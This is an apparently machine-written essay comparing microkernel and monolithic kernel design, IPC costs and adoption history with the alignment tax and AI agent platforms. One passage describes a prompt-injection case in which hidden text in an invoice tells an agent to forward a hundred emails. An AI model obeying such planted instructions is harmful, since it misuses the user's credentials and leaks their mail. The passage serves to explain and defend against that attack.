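# Why safer system architectures lost on performance, and what microkernels predict for AI agent platforms

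## Kernels, agent platforms and the cost of safety

A microkernel is an operating-system core that contains only a few basic mechanisms. Device drivers, file systems and networking, which Linux keeps in its core, run as separate programs with limited rights, so a fault in one need not crash or compromise the rest. The idea goes back to 1969, when Per Brinch Hansen and his team at the Danish company Regnecentralen completed a system for the RC 4000 computer whose core did little more than start programs and carry messages between them. Supporters have long argued that this design is safer. Other designs nevertheless came to dominate desktops and servers, while microkernels came to be used in modems, cars, aircraft and security chips.

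People who build AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read files and send email on someone's behalf, now face a similar choice. They can confine each part of the system tightly or let the whole system act with the user's full rights. Confinement has drawbacks, as it did for kernels, and several decades of kernel development provide evidence about who is willing to accept them.

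### Privileged and unprivileged code

A modern processor runs code in at least two modes. In privileged mode, code can do anything the hardware allows, including accessing devices, stopping any program, and changing the tables that determine which program owns which memory. In unprivileged mode, used by programs such as browsers and word processors, the hardware blocks these operations and confines each program to its own region of memory, called its address space. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode. When a program needs a privileged operation, such as reading from a disk, it makes a system call, a special instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode and transfers control to the kernel.

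Kernel designs differ in how much code runs in privileged mode. A monolithic kernel, such as Linux, includes the drivers, file systems and networking. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* contrasts Linux with the microkernel seL4, which handles only messages, threads (the units of running code) and virtual memory, in about 10,000 lines of code. Jochen Liedtke, the computer scientist who wrote the earlier microkernel L4, gave a strict rule for what to include: a function belongs in the kernel only if moving it outside would prevent the system from doing its job. A hybrid kernel, such as the one in Windows, is a compromise that is organised like a microkernel but runs its services in privileged mode, with no isolation between them.

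### One file read in each design

When a text editor on a monolithic kernel reads the first page of a file that is still on disk, it makes a system call, which is the first crossing between user mode and kernel mode. Inside the kernel, the general file code calls the code for the particular file system, which calls the disk driver. These are ordinary function calls. The kernel then copies the page into the editor's memory and returns, which is the second crossing.

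On a microkernel the file system and the disk driver are unprivileged programs, usually known as servers. Neither can reach the other's memory, so they exchange messages through the kernel. The term for this traffic is inter-process communication, or IPC. The same read now goes as follows:

1. The editor sends a request to the file server. The message enters the kernel (crossing 1) and comes out at the file server (crossing 2).
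2. The file server works out which disk block holds the page and sends a request to the disk driver (crossings 3 and 4).
3. The driver fetches the block and replies to the file server (crossings 5 and 6).
4. The file server replies to the editor with the page (crossings 7 and 8).

The microkernel therefore needs eight crossings, while the monolithic kernel needs two. The processor also changes address space four times to pass the request along and return the answer, which the monolithic kernel doesn't require. If the file server already has the page in memory, the second and third steps are unnecessary and the number of crossings falls to four. These counts exclude the crossings that either design adds when the disk signals that it has finished.

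### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

The extra crossings allow each component to have separate rights. Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, meaning that each component should have only the rights it needs for its own job. A disk driver, for example, needs access to the disk but not to the network code's memory or the user's passwords.

A bug can make a driver write to the wrong address. In a monolithic kernel, the driver shares memory and privileges with the rest of the kernel, so the write may corrupt the file system's records or the tables that control other programs. The kernel sometimes detects the error, but by then its own data is no longer reliable, so it usually halts the machine. In a microkernel system, the same driver runs as an ordinary program. The hardware blocks the write, the kernel stops the driver, and another program can start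 a fresh copy.

A restarted server has lost whatever it had in memory, so a crash in the networking server, for example, will drop open connections, and applications have to cope with that. A faulty driver can also still damage the kernel, because many devices can write directly to physical memory and the driver may direct its device to the wrong place. Preventing this requires extra hardware that restricts where devices may write.

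The same reasoning applies to attacks. The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for a system to be secure, and it includes everything that runs in privileged mode. In slides for a NATO audience, Gernot Heiser (2015), a computer scientist who works on seL4, put a monolithic kernel at 10 million lines of code and a microkernel at 10,000. He said that two to five bugs per thousand lines is normal for quality-assured code, and estimated that 10 to 25% of operating-system bugs are security holes. By these figures, the monolithic kernel would have between 2,000 and 12,500 security holes, and the microkernel between two and about a dozen.

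The sum is crude. No single machine runs all 10 million lines, because much of Linux is drivers for hardware that any given machine lacks. The estimate for seL4 is probably too high, because Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 microkernel* reports a mathematical proof that the kernel, some 12,000 lines of C by this count, behaves as its specification requires. Programs must also still trust the code they depend on after it moves out of the kernel. The text editor, for example, needs the file server to return the right page. But a program that never touches those files no longer has to trust the file server.

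### What an agent platform does

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the agent platform, turns some of that text into actions. The platform gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions, and the model can respond with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a file or send a message. The platform carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. An agent works by repeating this loop, perhaps hundreds of times in one task.

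A user might ask an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived yesterday. The model requests a search of the mailbox, for which the platform needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, that the user supplied when setting up the agent. The search returns an email with an attachment. The model requests the attachment, reads the amount and requests a payment, for which the platform uses a second credential. The platform may also load extensions, packages that add tools for, say, a calendar or a company database. Like drivers, extensions come from many different authors and work close to things of value. In the simplest arrangement, all of this runs under the user's own account, so a command that the model requests can touch any file the user can. A more careful arrangement runs the commands in a sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the operating system or the hardware, which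 limits the files, programs and networks they can reach.

Now suppose the invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last hundred emails to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the invoice as one run of text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to respect them, but nothing enforces the difference the way a processor enforces its two modes. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it produces a tool call that looks like any other, and the platform executes it with the user's credentials. In this attack, called prompt injection, nobody has to break into the mail server or steal a password, because the agent already has the access the attacker wants. The damage depends largely on what else the agent has permission to do.

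*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) holds that a safe action must meet all three of these conditions: it accomplishes what the user intended, it uses only authority the user granted, and it is not under an adversary's control. The second condition amounts to least privilege. The paper argues that the prevailing tests, which record only whether a model refuses or complies, omit this condition and merge the other two into a single score.

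The paper also argues that training on inputs and outputs cannot teach a model to meet these conditions, because the input does not contain the user's intent or the limits of the authority. This is probably too strong as a general claim, since a platform can write the limits into the model's input. But a model given the limits may still overstep them, whereas withholding a credential does not depend on the model's judgement.

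### The alignment tax

The extra burden of making AI safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The first known use of the term is in a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019, where he credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* quotes him describing the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called it "extra technical cost for safety" in a comment under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019).

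In *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, markovial uses "tax" to cover developer time, computing power and lost performance, so it need not be money. According to the entry, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness and people must choose between an unaligned system and none. For the cases in between, Christiano distinguished between getting companies and governments to accept the tax and doing research that lowers it. Both remedies have counterparts in the history of kernels, where some industries came to demand proof of safety and some engineers worked on faster messages.

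Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked at OpenAI, divides the cost into three kinds:

- **Performance tax.** The aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. The first version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, lost ground on some question-answering and translation tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in.
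- **Development tax.** Alignment takes researchers' time, computing power and paid human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of this does not grow with the size of the model.
- **Time-to-deployment tax.** The finished model reaches users later. The work took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the tools and data existed, though Leike expects more capable models to need new methods, and so new delays.

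Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made much the same division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date. The division also fits kernels fairly well. Extra boundary crossings are a performance tax, the work of turning drivers into separate programs is a development tax, and any resulting delay in shipping the product is the third kind of tax.

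Leike compares performance taxes by converting them into the computing power a model uses at inference, when it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. The extra computing power can be used for best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. That figure is right if the four answers come on top of a failed first attempt. If the system can identify the hard tasks in advance, it uses on average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing power, and the tax is 30%. In general, when a share f of tasks needs n answers instead of one, the tax is f × (n − 1).

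The conversion works only where more computing power can restore the lost performance, which it cannot do when a safety measure removes a function. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Similarly, an agent without permission to send email cannot send a message however many times it tries.

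The tax people will accept depends on the market. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive among competing language models, because customers can switch easily. He suggests a much larger tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research for the next generation of models, because they have no rival product. If that research would take 1% of the new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

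The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's evaluations, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model had been trained to be helpful.

Recent measurements of how much performance models lose when trained to refuse harmful requests range from a large loss to none. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that such training cut one reasoning model's average accuracy from 63% to 56% or to 32%, depending on the training data. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three of four models stayed within about two points of their earlier score on a broad knowledge test, while the fourth lost about three points. The training method explains part of the difference. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment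 with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model lost less reasoning ability when it was corrected on answers it had generated itself during training than when it imitated fixed examples. These studies measured only the effect of training the model, not the performance lost when a platform restricts the tools, files and credentials it gives to an agent.

### The puzzle

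In 1993, Liedtke showed that messages in L4 could be 10 to 20 times faster than in other microkernels of the time (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016, *L4 microkernels*). Desktops and servers still stayed with monolithic and hybrid kernels, which suggests that performance overhead did not decide the fate of microkernels. Microkernels did win several other markets, so their drawbacks cannot have been prohibitive everywhere.

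Other causes might explain the split: engineering effort, the need to keep existing programs running, who pays when a system fails, certification rules, and established kernels' later adoption of some of the protection. These causes don't all apply equally to agents. A security check that takes microseconds hardly matters when a model takes seconds to answer, but a company that would have to rewrite all its extensions for a safer platform is in much the same position as one that had to rewrite its drivers. What we can learn about agents from the history of kernels therefore depends on which of these causes produced the split and which of them also apply to agent platforms.

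## What isolation buys and what it costs at run time

### Flaws that a microkernel would have contained

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) tests the claim that microkernels are safer. It examines all 115 critical Linux security flaws known by late 2017, meaning those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and considers what each would have allowed an attacker to do if Linux had been a set of separate servers on a microkernel.

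Nobody had built a system on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, so they reasoned about an imaginary one. They assumed it ran an application that had no bugs of its own and needed the network, stored files and the screen. For each flaw they asked whether an attacker could read or alter the application's data, or stop the application from working. They assumed the worst each time, so if a flaw might let an attacker run arbitrary code, they assumed it would. Two authors judged each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had descriptions too thin to judge, which left 112.

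| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel also has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the attacker to stopping one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits the attacker to one service, but data may leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless peripherals. A malicious Wi-Fi packet could make the driver compute a negative length, which a copying routine then treated as a very large one, so the attacker's data overwrote the kernel's memory. On a microkernel, the same bug would give the attacker only the driver's own rights, and the driver needs little more than the right to talk to the Wi-Fi server. Moving code out of the kernel doesn't help with the 12 flaws in the second row, because they are in code for jobs that any kernel must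 do itself, such as managing memory pages. Isolation also wouldn't contain one flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, because the driver needs access to a shared hardware connection that an attacker could use to rewrite the software that runs before the kernel starts.

The authors concluded that a formally verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the flaws and that 96% would no longer have been critical. The 96% figure is a much weaker measure of safety because it includes the 43 flaws that could still expose or alter data.

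The line between the third and fourth rows also depends on how the application is written. For example, an application that encrypts its files loses less when an attacker takes over the file server. The paper's text uses this argument to classify one file-system flaw as a threat to availability alone, but its full list of results says the same flaw also exposes and alters data. Most existing applications take no such precautions, since on Linux they have to trust the whole kernel anyway.

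The study reports a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which doesn't cover errors of judgement. It doesn't report how often the first two judges disagreed. It also doesn't count any new flaws that a system of many servers might introduce, for instance in the code that passes requests between them.

All three authors worked at the institutions in Sydney where seL4 was developed, and Heiser has campaigned for the design. In his blog article on the study, which the vendor Cog Systems reposted as *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), he calls using systems like Linux in security- or safety-critical applications "at best grossly negligent". But the list of flaws is published, so others can check how each one was classified. The 29% figure looks the most reliable, because it depends mostly on drivers and features that the application never uses.

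### The cost formula

Isolation costs processor time, and a short formula gives the amount:

**share of processor time lost = crossings per second × time per crossing + indirect losses**

On a microkernel, the simplest approach is to count whole messages, each of which makes two crossings. The indirect losses come from the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used instructions and data, and from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recently used entries from the tables that map each program's memory. When control passes to another program, its instructions, data and table entries displace some of the first program's, so the first program runs more slowly for a while after it resumes.

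*Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (Liedtke, 1993) reports measurements of realistic message rates. On Liedtke's own system, with one person using the machine, programs typically exchanged between 500 and 2,000 messages a second. Scrolling through a file in an editor raised the rate above 10,000.

*From L3 to seL4* (Elphinstone and Heiser, 2013) compares how long two kernels took to deliver a short message on the same 50 MHz Intel 486 processor. Mach, a microkernel from Carnegie Mellon University, took 115 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), and Liedtke's kernel took 5 µs. Liedtke published his result under the name of his older system, L3, but the kernel was already an interim version of the redesign that became L4. In a recent measurement on a 3.4 GHz Intel processor, seL4 took about 0.23 µs.

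| Kernel | Time per message | Loss at 2,000 messages a second | Loss at 10,000 messages a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach, 1993 | 115 µs | 23% | 115% |
| L4, 1993 | 5 µs | 1% | 5% |
| seL4, 2026 | 0.23 µs | 0.05% | 0.23% |

A loss of 115% means the machine can't keep up. Mach on this processor could deliver at most about 8,700 messages a second, even if it did nothing else. The ordinary rate of 2,000 would take almost a quarter of the processor's time, before any indirect losses, while the same traffic on L4 took hardly any.

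### Why Mach was slow

Mach passed messages faster than most Unix systems of its time. *On µ-Kernel Construction* (Liedtke, 1995) surveys published figures for sending a byte from one program to another and back. On hardware of roughly the same speed, most Unix systems took 400 to 800 µs, while Mach took 230. But Unix programs seldom needed to exchange messages, whereas programs on Mach depended on them even to read a file.

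The best-known measurements of the whole effect are by Chen and Bershad (1993), in *The Impact of Operating System Structure on Memory System Performance*. They ran thirteen programs on a 25 MHz DEC workstation under both Ultrix, DEC's monolithic version of Unix, and Mach 3.0 with a Unix server running as an ordinary program on top. The two systems shared an ancestor and much of their code. Chen and Bershad modified the programs and both systems to record every memory address they used, then fed the records into a simulation of the workstation's caches.

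The Andrew benchmark, a standard file-system test, took 112 seconds of elapsed time on Mach and 99 on Ultrix, but the GNU C compiler took 3.7 seconds on Mach and 4.2 on Ultrix. The results were mixed because Ultrix spent longer waiting for the disk. It made about 1.4 times as many disk requests, partly because it was more cautious about saving file records. This had little to do with kernel structure, so Chen and Bershad left idle time out of the rest of their analysis.

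Mach did worse when the waiting is excluded. In the compiler run, the processor executed 35.9 million instructions on Mach and 29.3 million on Ultrix, and memory stalls added an average of 0.69 cycles per instruction on Mach and 0.43 on Ultrix. If each instruction also takes one cycle to execute, the run used about 45% more processor cycles on Mach than on Ultrix.

Chen and Bershad found that sending messages accounted for only a small part of the extra instructions. They concluded that speeding up messages alone would have "a limited impact on overall system performance". Bershad had already made a similar case in a 1992 position paper, *The Increasing Irrelevance of IPC Performance for Microkernel-Based Operating Systems*. Many readers drew the stronger conclusion that microkernels were slow by nature.

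Liedtke answered in 1995 by reanalyzing the same data. He first separated the time the processor spent waiting on the operating system's own cache misses, which occur when it must fetch data from main memory, from all other waiting. The other waiting was practically the same on both systems. In the compiler run, the processor waited 0.256 cycles per instruction longer in total under Mach than under Ultrix, and 0.258 longer for system cache misses, so those misses explained the entire gap.

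Liedtke then looked at what caused the extra misses. Some cache misses occur because two pieces of data compete for the same slot, and a large share of these might have pointed to a problem with splitting a system into parts. Others occur because the software uses more memory than the cache can hold, and Mach's extra misses were mainly of this kind. Liedtke ruled out the Unix server as the cause because it executed fewer instructions than the matching code in Ultrix. He also ruled out a small library that translated system calls, because it caused at most 3% of the overhead. He concluded that the Mach kernel itself was using too much of the cache.

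This is an argument by elimination from the designer of a competing kernel, and it assumes that the Unix server used the cache much as Ultrix did. But a separate measurement supports it. The simplest call into Mach, which returns the calling thread's identity, took 900 cycles on the 486. The hardware needs 107 cycles to enter and leave the kernel, so Mach added about 800. Liedtke's kernel added 15 cycles, or up to 72 when the caches were cold.

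The two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. Chen and Bershad were right that the time spent sending messages did not explain Mach's losses. Liedtke argued that a bulky kernel disturbs the caches every time it runs, so a smaller one would reduce both parts of the formula. Some of Mach's bulk came from making it portable, not from isolation. Its designers had put most of its memory management into a layer that could run on any processor, and Chen and Bershad found that this layer had more overhead than the processor-specific code in either system. Liedtke thought a microkernel should give up portability altogether. Even the move from the 486 to its compatible successor, the Pentium, required changes in about half of his kernel's modules.

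### How L4 became fast

Liedtke first worked out how fast the 486 could deliver a message. At minimum, the sender names the receiver and enters the kernel, and the kernel finds the receiver, switches to its address space and returns to unprivileged mode. This takes 20 instructions and 127 cycles. The switch also empties the TLB, and reloading five entries adds 45 cycles, for a total of 172, or about 3.5 µs. He aimed for 350 cycles and reached 250, the 5 µs in the table above.

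He got there by combining many changes. The main ones were these:

1. **Fewer system calls.** A request and its reply would normally take four calls, because each side has to send and also to wait. L4 let the client send a request and wait for the answer in one call, and let the server reply and wait for the next request in another. Without the server's combined call, a short message would have taken 18% longer.
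2. **Short messages in registers.** Between 50% and 80% of messages on Liedtke's system carried no more than 8 bytes of data. The kernel left these in the processor's registers while it switched programs, so it had nothing to copy. This was the largest saving for short messages, which would otherwise have taken 49% longer.
3. **One copy for long messages.** Most microkernels copied a message from the sender into the kernel and then from the kernel to the receiver. L4 briefly mapped the receiver's memory into a part of the sender's address space that only the kernel could use, and copied the message straight across. Without this, a 4-kilobyte message would have taken more than two and a half times as long.
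4. **Less bookkeeping.** A conventional kernel takes the waiting sender off the list of threads that are ready to run and puts the receiver on it. L4 only changed a status marker on each thread and tidied the list later. Doing the work immediately would have added 23% to a short message.
5. **A direct switch.** The kernel gave the processor straight to the receiver, without going through the scheduler to decide which thread should run next.
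6. **Compact code and data.** Liedtke packed the code and tables used for messages into as few memory pages as possible. A short message touched only 592 bytes, or 7% of the processor's 8-kilobyte cache.

The last change most directly addressed the problem he later identified in Mach. The changes also reinforced one another, so removing all of them would have reduced performance by more than the sum of the individual figures.

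Later L4 kernels dropped several of these techniques. Heiser and Elphinstone removed support for long messages, which programs rarely used and which complicated the kernel. They found that passing messages in registers saved 10% on one ARM processor and 4% on a newer one. On recent Intel-type processors it slowed programs down overall, because compilers need the registers. Liedtke's deferred bookkeeping was also dropped, because nobody could guarantee how long the postponed work would take. Typical L4 kernels still stayed within 10 to 20% of the time the hardware operations themselves take. The speed therefore came from keeping the kernel small and treating the message path as its most important code, rather than from any particular trick.

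### Message costs from 1993 to 2026

The figures up to 2013 in this table are selected from Heiser and Elphinstone. The latest come from seL4's *Performance* page of November 2026.

| Kernel | Year | Processor | Clock (MHz) | Cycles | µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original L4 | 1993 | Intel 486 | 50 | 250 | 5.00 |
| Original L4 | 1997 | Pentium | 160 | 121 | 0.75 |
| Hazelnut | 2002 | Pentium 4 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1.38 |
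| Pistachio | 2005 | Itanium 2 | 1,500 | 36 | 0.02 |
| seL4 | 2013 | Intel Core i7-4770 (32-bit) | 3,400 | 301 | 0.09 |
| seL4 | 2013 | ARM Cortex-A9 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.32 |
| seL4 | 2026 | Intel Core i7-4770 (64-bit) | 3,400 | 790 | 0.23 |
| seL4 | 2026 | ARM Cortex-A9 | 1,000 | 372 | 0.37 |
| seL4 | 2026 | ARM Cortex-A57 | 1,900 | 419 | 0.22 |

The number of cycles a message takes depends heavily on the processor. Hazelnut and Pistachio were both highly optimised, yet a message took more than fifty times as many cycles on the Pentium 4 as on the Itanium. The Pentium 4 figure is uncertain, because Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* lists 1,008 cycles for the same kernel and processor. seL4's figure on the Core i7-4770 rose from 301 cycles in 2013 to 790 in 2026, but the first is for a 32-bit version and the second for a 64-bit version. The test conditions may also have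 differed, so the rise doesn't show that seL4 became slower.

Nearly all these numbers come from people who build L4 kernels, and some of the early ones were too favorable. *Achieved IPC Performance* (Liedtke, Elphinstone and colleagues, 1997) reported 45 cycles on DEC's Alpha processor, but the kernel was incomplete, and the finished version needed 70 to 80.

The older figures also leave out the indirect losses. According to Trustworthy Systems, they come from tests in which two programs exchange minimal messages in a tight loop, so everything the programs need stays in the cache. In a 1995 paper, Liedtke measured part of the indirect loss on a 90 MHz Pentium. He had a program send a request to a server, receive the answer and then touch all the memory pages it had been working with. This took 6.3 µs with 2 pages and 12.7 µs with 64. Most of the increase came from reloading the TLB, so for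 a program with a lot of data the indirect loss could be as large as the direct one. When Liedtke used a feature of the Pentium to switch address spaces without emptying the TLB, the times fell to 3.2 and 3.6 µs.

The time per message fell by a factor of about 20 between the first row of the table and the 2026 Intel row because clocks got faster, even though the number of cycles per message rose from 250 to 790. In 1993, a 50 MHz processor handling 10,000 messages a second handled one every 5,000 cycles and spent 5% of its time on them. At one message every 5,000 cycles, a 3.4 GHz processor would handle 680,000 a second and spend about 16% of its time on them. Messages take a smaller share of processor time than in 1993 only if the number sent per second has grown more slowly than clock speed.

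### Linux on two microkernels

Fast messages don't guarantee a fast system, as Chen and Bershad had warned. Härtig, Hohmuth, Liedtke and colleagues (1997) tested this in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* by moving Linux onto L4 and running ordinary programs. In their version, L4Linux, Linux ran as a single unprivileged server that programs reached through messages. Existing Linux programs ran without modification. The team left the main body of Linux unchanged and wrote about 6,500 lines of new code to connect it to L4. The project took about 14 engineer-months, including the tests.

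"The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems" compared L4Linux with ordinary Linux and with MkLinux, a version of Linux on Mach, all on the same 133 MHz Pentium. One form of MkLinux ran Linux as an unprivileged server, as L4Linux did. The other ran it in privileged mode inside the kernel's address space, which made communication faster but gave up the isolation. MkLinux's developers had adapted Linux's memory management to suit Mach, so the comparison did not put MkLinux at a disadvantage in that respect.

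The smallest test was the getpid system call, which returns a program's identification number and does almost no work. The largest was AIM, a commercial benchmark that simulates many users running a mix of jobs and raises the load until the system can handle no more. The AIM results in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* appear here beside those for getpid and pipes, the standard Unix channel between two programs.

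| System | getpid (cycles) | Pipe delay (µs) | AIM: most jobs per minute | AIM: average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 223 | 29 | 130 | – |
| L4Linux | 526 | 46 | 123 | 8.3% |
| MkLinux inside the kernel | 2,050 | 316 | 95 | 29% |
| MkLinux as a server | 14,710 | 722 | 81 | 49% |

In the second and third rows, L4Linux kept Linux isolated from the kernel and lost 8.3%, while MkLinux gave up that isolation and still lost 29%. The way Mach was built therefore slowed Linux more than isolation on a well-built kernel did. Results were similar for compiling Linux itself, where L4Linux was 6 to 7% slower than ordinary Linux and 10 to 20% faster than either form of MkLinux.

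An early mistake by the L4Linux team supports the same conclusion. Their first version gave the Linux server a separate address space for every program it served, so that it could reach each program's data easily. These address spaces were too large for L4's fast switching method, so every system call emptied the TLB, and getpid took 18 µs. After the team went back to a single address space for the server, getpid took 4 µs on the same kernel and hardware.

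In a post to the Linux kernel mailing list, the developer Ingo Molnar (1997) called the paper "largely misleading" and argued that L4 in its current form was only a layer for passing on system calls. His criticism of the design was reasonable, because the team had not divided Linux up. All its drivers, file systems and networking still shared one address space, so a bad driver could still corrupt the rest of Linux. L4Linux protected L4 and any separate programs running beside Linux, but it gave Linux's own programs almost none of the protection that Biggs and colleagues counted.

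The best-known figures for the security benefit and the slowdown describe two different systems. The figure of 29% of critical flaws removed is for a system in which every driver and service runs separately with minimal rights. The slowdown of 5 to 10%, which Härtig and colleagues give as typical, comes from putting one boundary around all of Linux.

### Why the number of crossings still matters

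Dividing Linux into separate servers adds messages. In L4Linux, a file read takes two messages, a request and a reply. When the file server and the disk driver are separate, a read from disk takes four.

Message overhead matters more when each request involves less work. On a Core i7-4770, a request takes 790 cycles and a reply 653, or 1,443 together, according to seL4's 2026 figures. If the server does 100,000 cycles of work per request, the messages take 1.4% of the total. With 10,000 cycles of work they take 13%, and with 1,000 cycles 59%. Biggs and colleagues describe message overhead as a tiny fraction of a typical system service. That holds for a service such as a disk read, but not for very short ones. In 1997, for example, getpid took 2.4 times as many cycles on L4Linux as on ordinary Linux.

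Designers can reduce the number of messages by sending several requests together, letting two programs share memory for large amounts of data, or putting services that constantly talk to each other in the same server. With shared memory, one program may change the data while the other is checking it. Combining services brings back some of the risk that separation was meant to remove. Faster kernels have made this trade-off much easier, but it remains, and engineers at Huawei encountered it again when they counted boundary crossings on phones.

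## Why faster microkernels still did not win desktops and servers

By 1997, L4 could run Linux as an isolated server with a slowdown of only 5 to 10%, yet no major desktop or server system moved to such a design in the following decades. Either customers would not accept even that slowdown, or something other than performance kept the older designs in place.

### The catch-up argument

In *the true reason why c++ always wins*, a post to a Unix history mailing list, Theodore Ts'o (2026) recalls Rick Rashid saying that he did not expect microkernels to be viable. Rashid led the Mach project at Carnegie Mellon and later joined Microsoft. He said a microkernel could be as efficient as a monolithic kernel, but only through clever tricks that took much more time and engineering. Meanwhile, developers would make the monolithic kernel faster and add features, so the microkernel would never keep up.

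Ts'o, one of the earliest Linux developers, was quoting Rashid from memory and was unsure which meeting the remark came from. His post is therefore weak evidence of Rashid's exact words, but simple arithmetic shows when the reasoning holds.

Suppose that one unit of progress is what one engineer on a monolithic kernel achieves in a year. The monolithic kernel starts G units ahead and has M engineers. The microkernel has K engineers, who need c times as much work for each unit. After t years:

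**gap = G + (M − K/c) × t**

The gap closes only if K is larger than c × M, and closing it takes G ÷ (K/c − M) years. The table uses invented figures: a lead of 300 units, 100 engineers on the monolithic kernel, and 50% more work per unit on the microkernel (c = 1.5).

| Engineers on the microkernel | Units per year | Gap after 5 years | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 633 | never |
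| 100 | 67 | 467 | never |
| 150 | 100 | 300 | never |
| 200 | 133 | 133 | 9 years |
| 300 | 200 | none (200 ahead) | 3 years |

A team of equal size falls further behind every year, and would even if both teams had started level. It would need 50% more engineers just to keep the gap constant.

The result depends on c staying above 1. Supporters of microkernels expect c to fall below 1 in the long run, because separate components should be easier to change than one large program. If each unit took the microkernel team only 0.8 times as much work, a team of 100 would close the gap in 12 years. Heiser's lecture slides *Microkernels in a Bit More Depth* (2008) cited a study of successive Linux versions, in which the size of the modules had grown steadily but the links between them through shared variables had grown exponentially. Heiser concluded that "the present Linux model is doomed". Eighteen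 years later, Linux runs most of the world's servers. Either the trend did not continue, or Linux attracted enough developers to cope with it.

The formula also assumes that customers always want the latest features. A customer who needs a fixed set of functions worth 100 units can get them from 50 microkernel engineers in three years, whatever happens to Linux. Modems and braking systems are closer to that case than desktops, whose users expect support for every new printer and graphics card.

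In Ts'o's experience, people choose the file system with the best performance figures, even if they don't need the speed and the test doesn't resemble their own work. He mentions that the database company Oracle used to advertise its benchmark results on the back cover of *Business Week*. If he is right, a system that is 5 to 10% slower can lose a sale even when nobody would notice the difference in use, particularly since buyers have no comparable figure for security. This is one developer's observation, but it explains how speed could still matter after L4 had removed most of the practical difference.

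### The compatibility trap

People buy a computer to run particular programs, and software companies write programs for systems that already have many users. Hardware makers choose which systems to write drivers for in the same way. A new system has neither programs nor users, so it struggles to attract either, whatever its design. The Register's *OS/2 a quarter century on* (2012) reports that a lack of programs written for OS/2, IBM's rival to Windows, convinced IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, to give up on it in 1995. The version IBM was then selling for ordinary PCs was not a microkernel system.

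The obvious remedy is to make the new system run existing programs. Supporting POSIX, the standard that defines which functions a Unix system should offer and how they should behave, helps less than one might expect.

*Workplace Microkernel and OS* (Brett Fleisch and Mark Allan Co, 1997) distinguishes API compatibility from ABI compatibility. An application program interface (API) is the set of functions a program can call. An application binary interface (ABI) sets the form in which the processor and the system load the finished program. POSIX is an API, so a system that supports it can run a Unix program only after someone with the source code rebuilds the program for that system. Most buyers of commercial software have no source code, so they need binary compatibility. A new system would have had to support both the functions and the binary format of AIX, IBM's version of Unix, to run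 the programs AIX customers already owned.

Partial support for an API is also worth less than its percentage suggests, because a program may fail if a single function is missing. If a program needs 50 functions and each independently has a 99% chance of being present, all 50 will be present only about 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real gaps tend to cluster. Many popular programs also use functions that a basic Unix standard doesn't cover, such as those for windows and networking.

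POSIX does not make drivers portable. A driver uses functions inside the kernel, and these differ between kernels, so a new kernel needs either new drivers or a layer that imitates the old kernel.

Microkernel developers can avoid most of this work by running an entire existing system as one server, as in L4Linux. This keeps the system's programs and drivers but provides little protection between its parts. Splitting the system into separate servers provides that protection but requires the engineering work in Rashid's argument.

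### The debate of 1992

In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, posted a message called "LINUX is obsolete" to an online forum for users of MINIX, a small Unix-like system he had written for teaching. Linux was then a few months old and a hobby of Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange.

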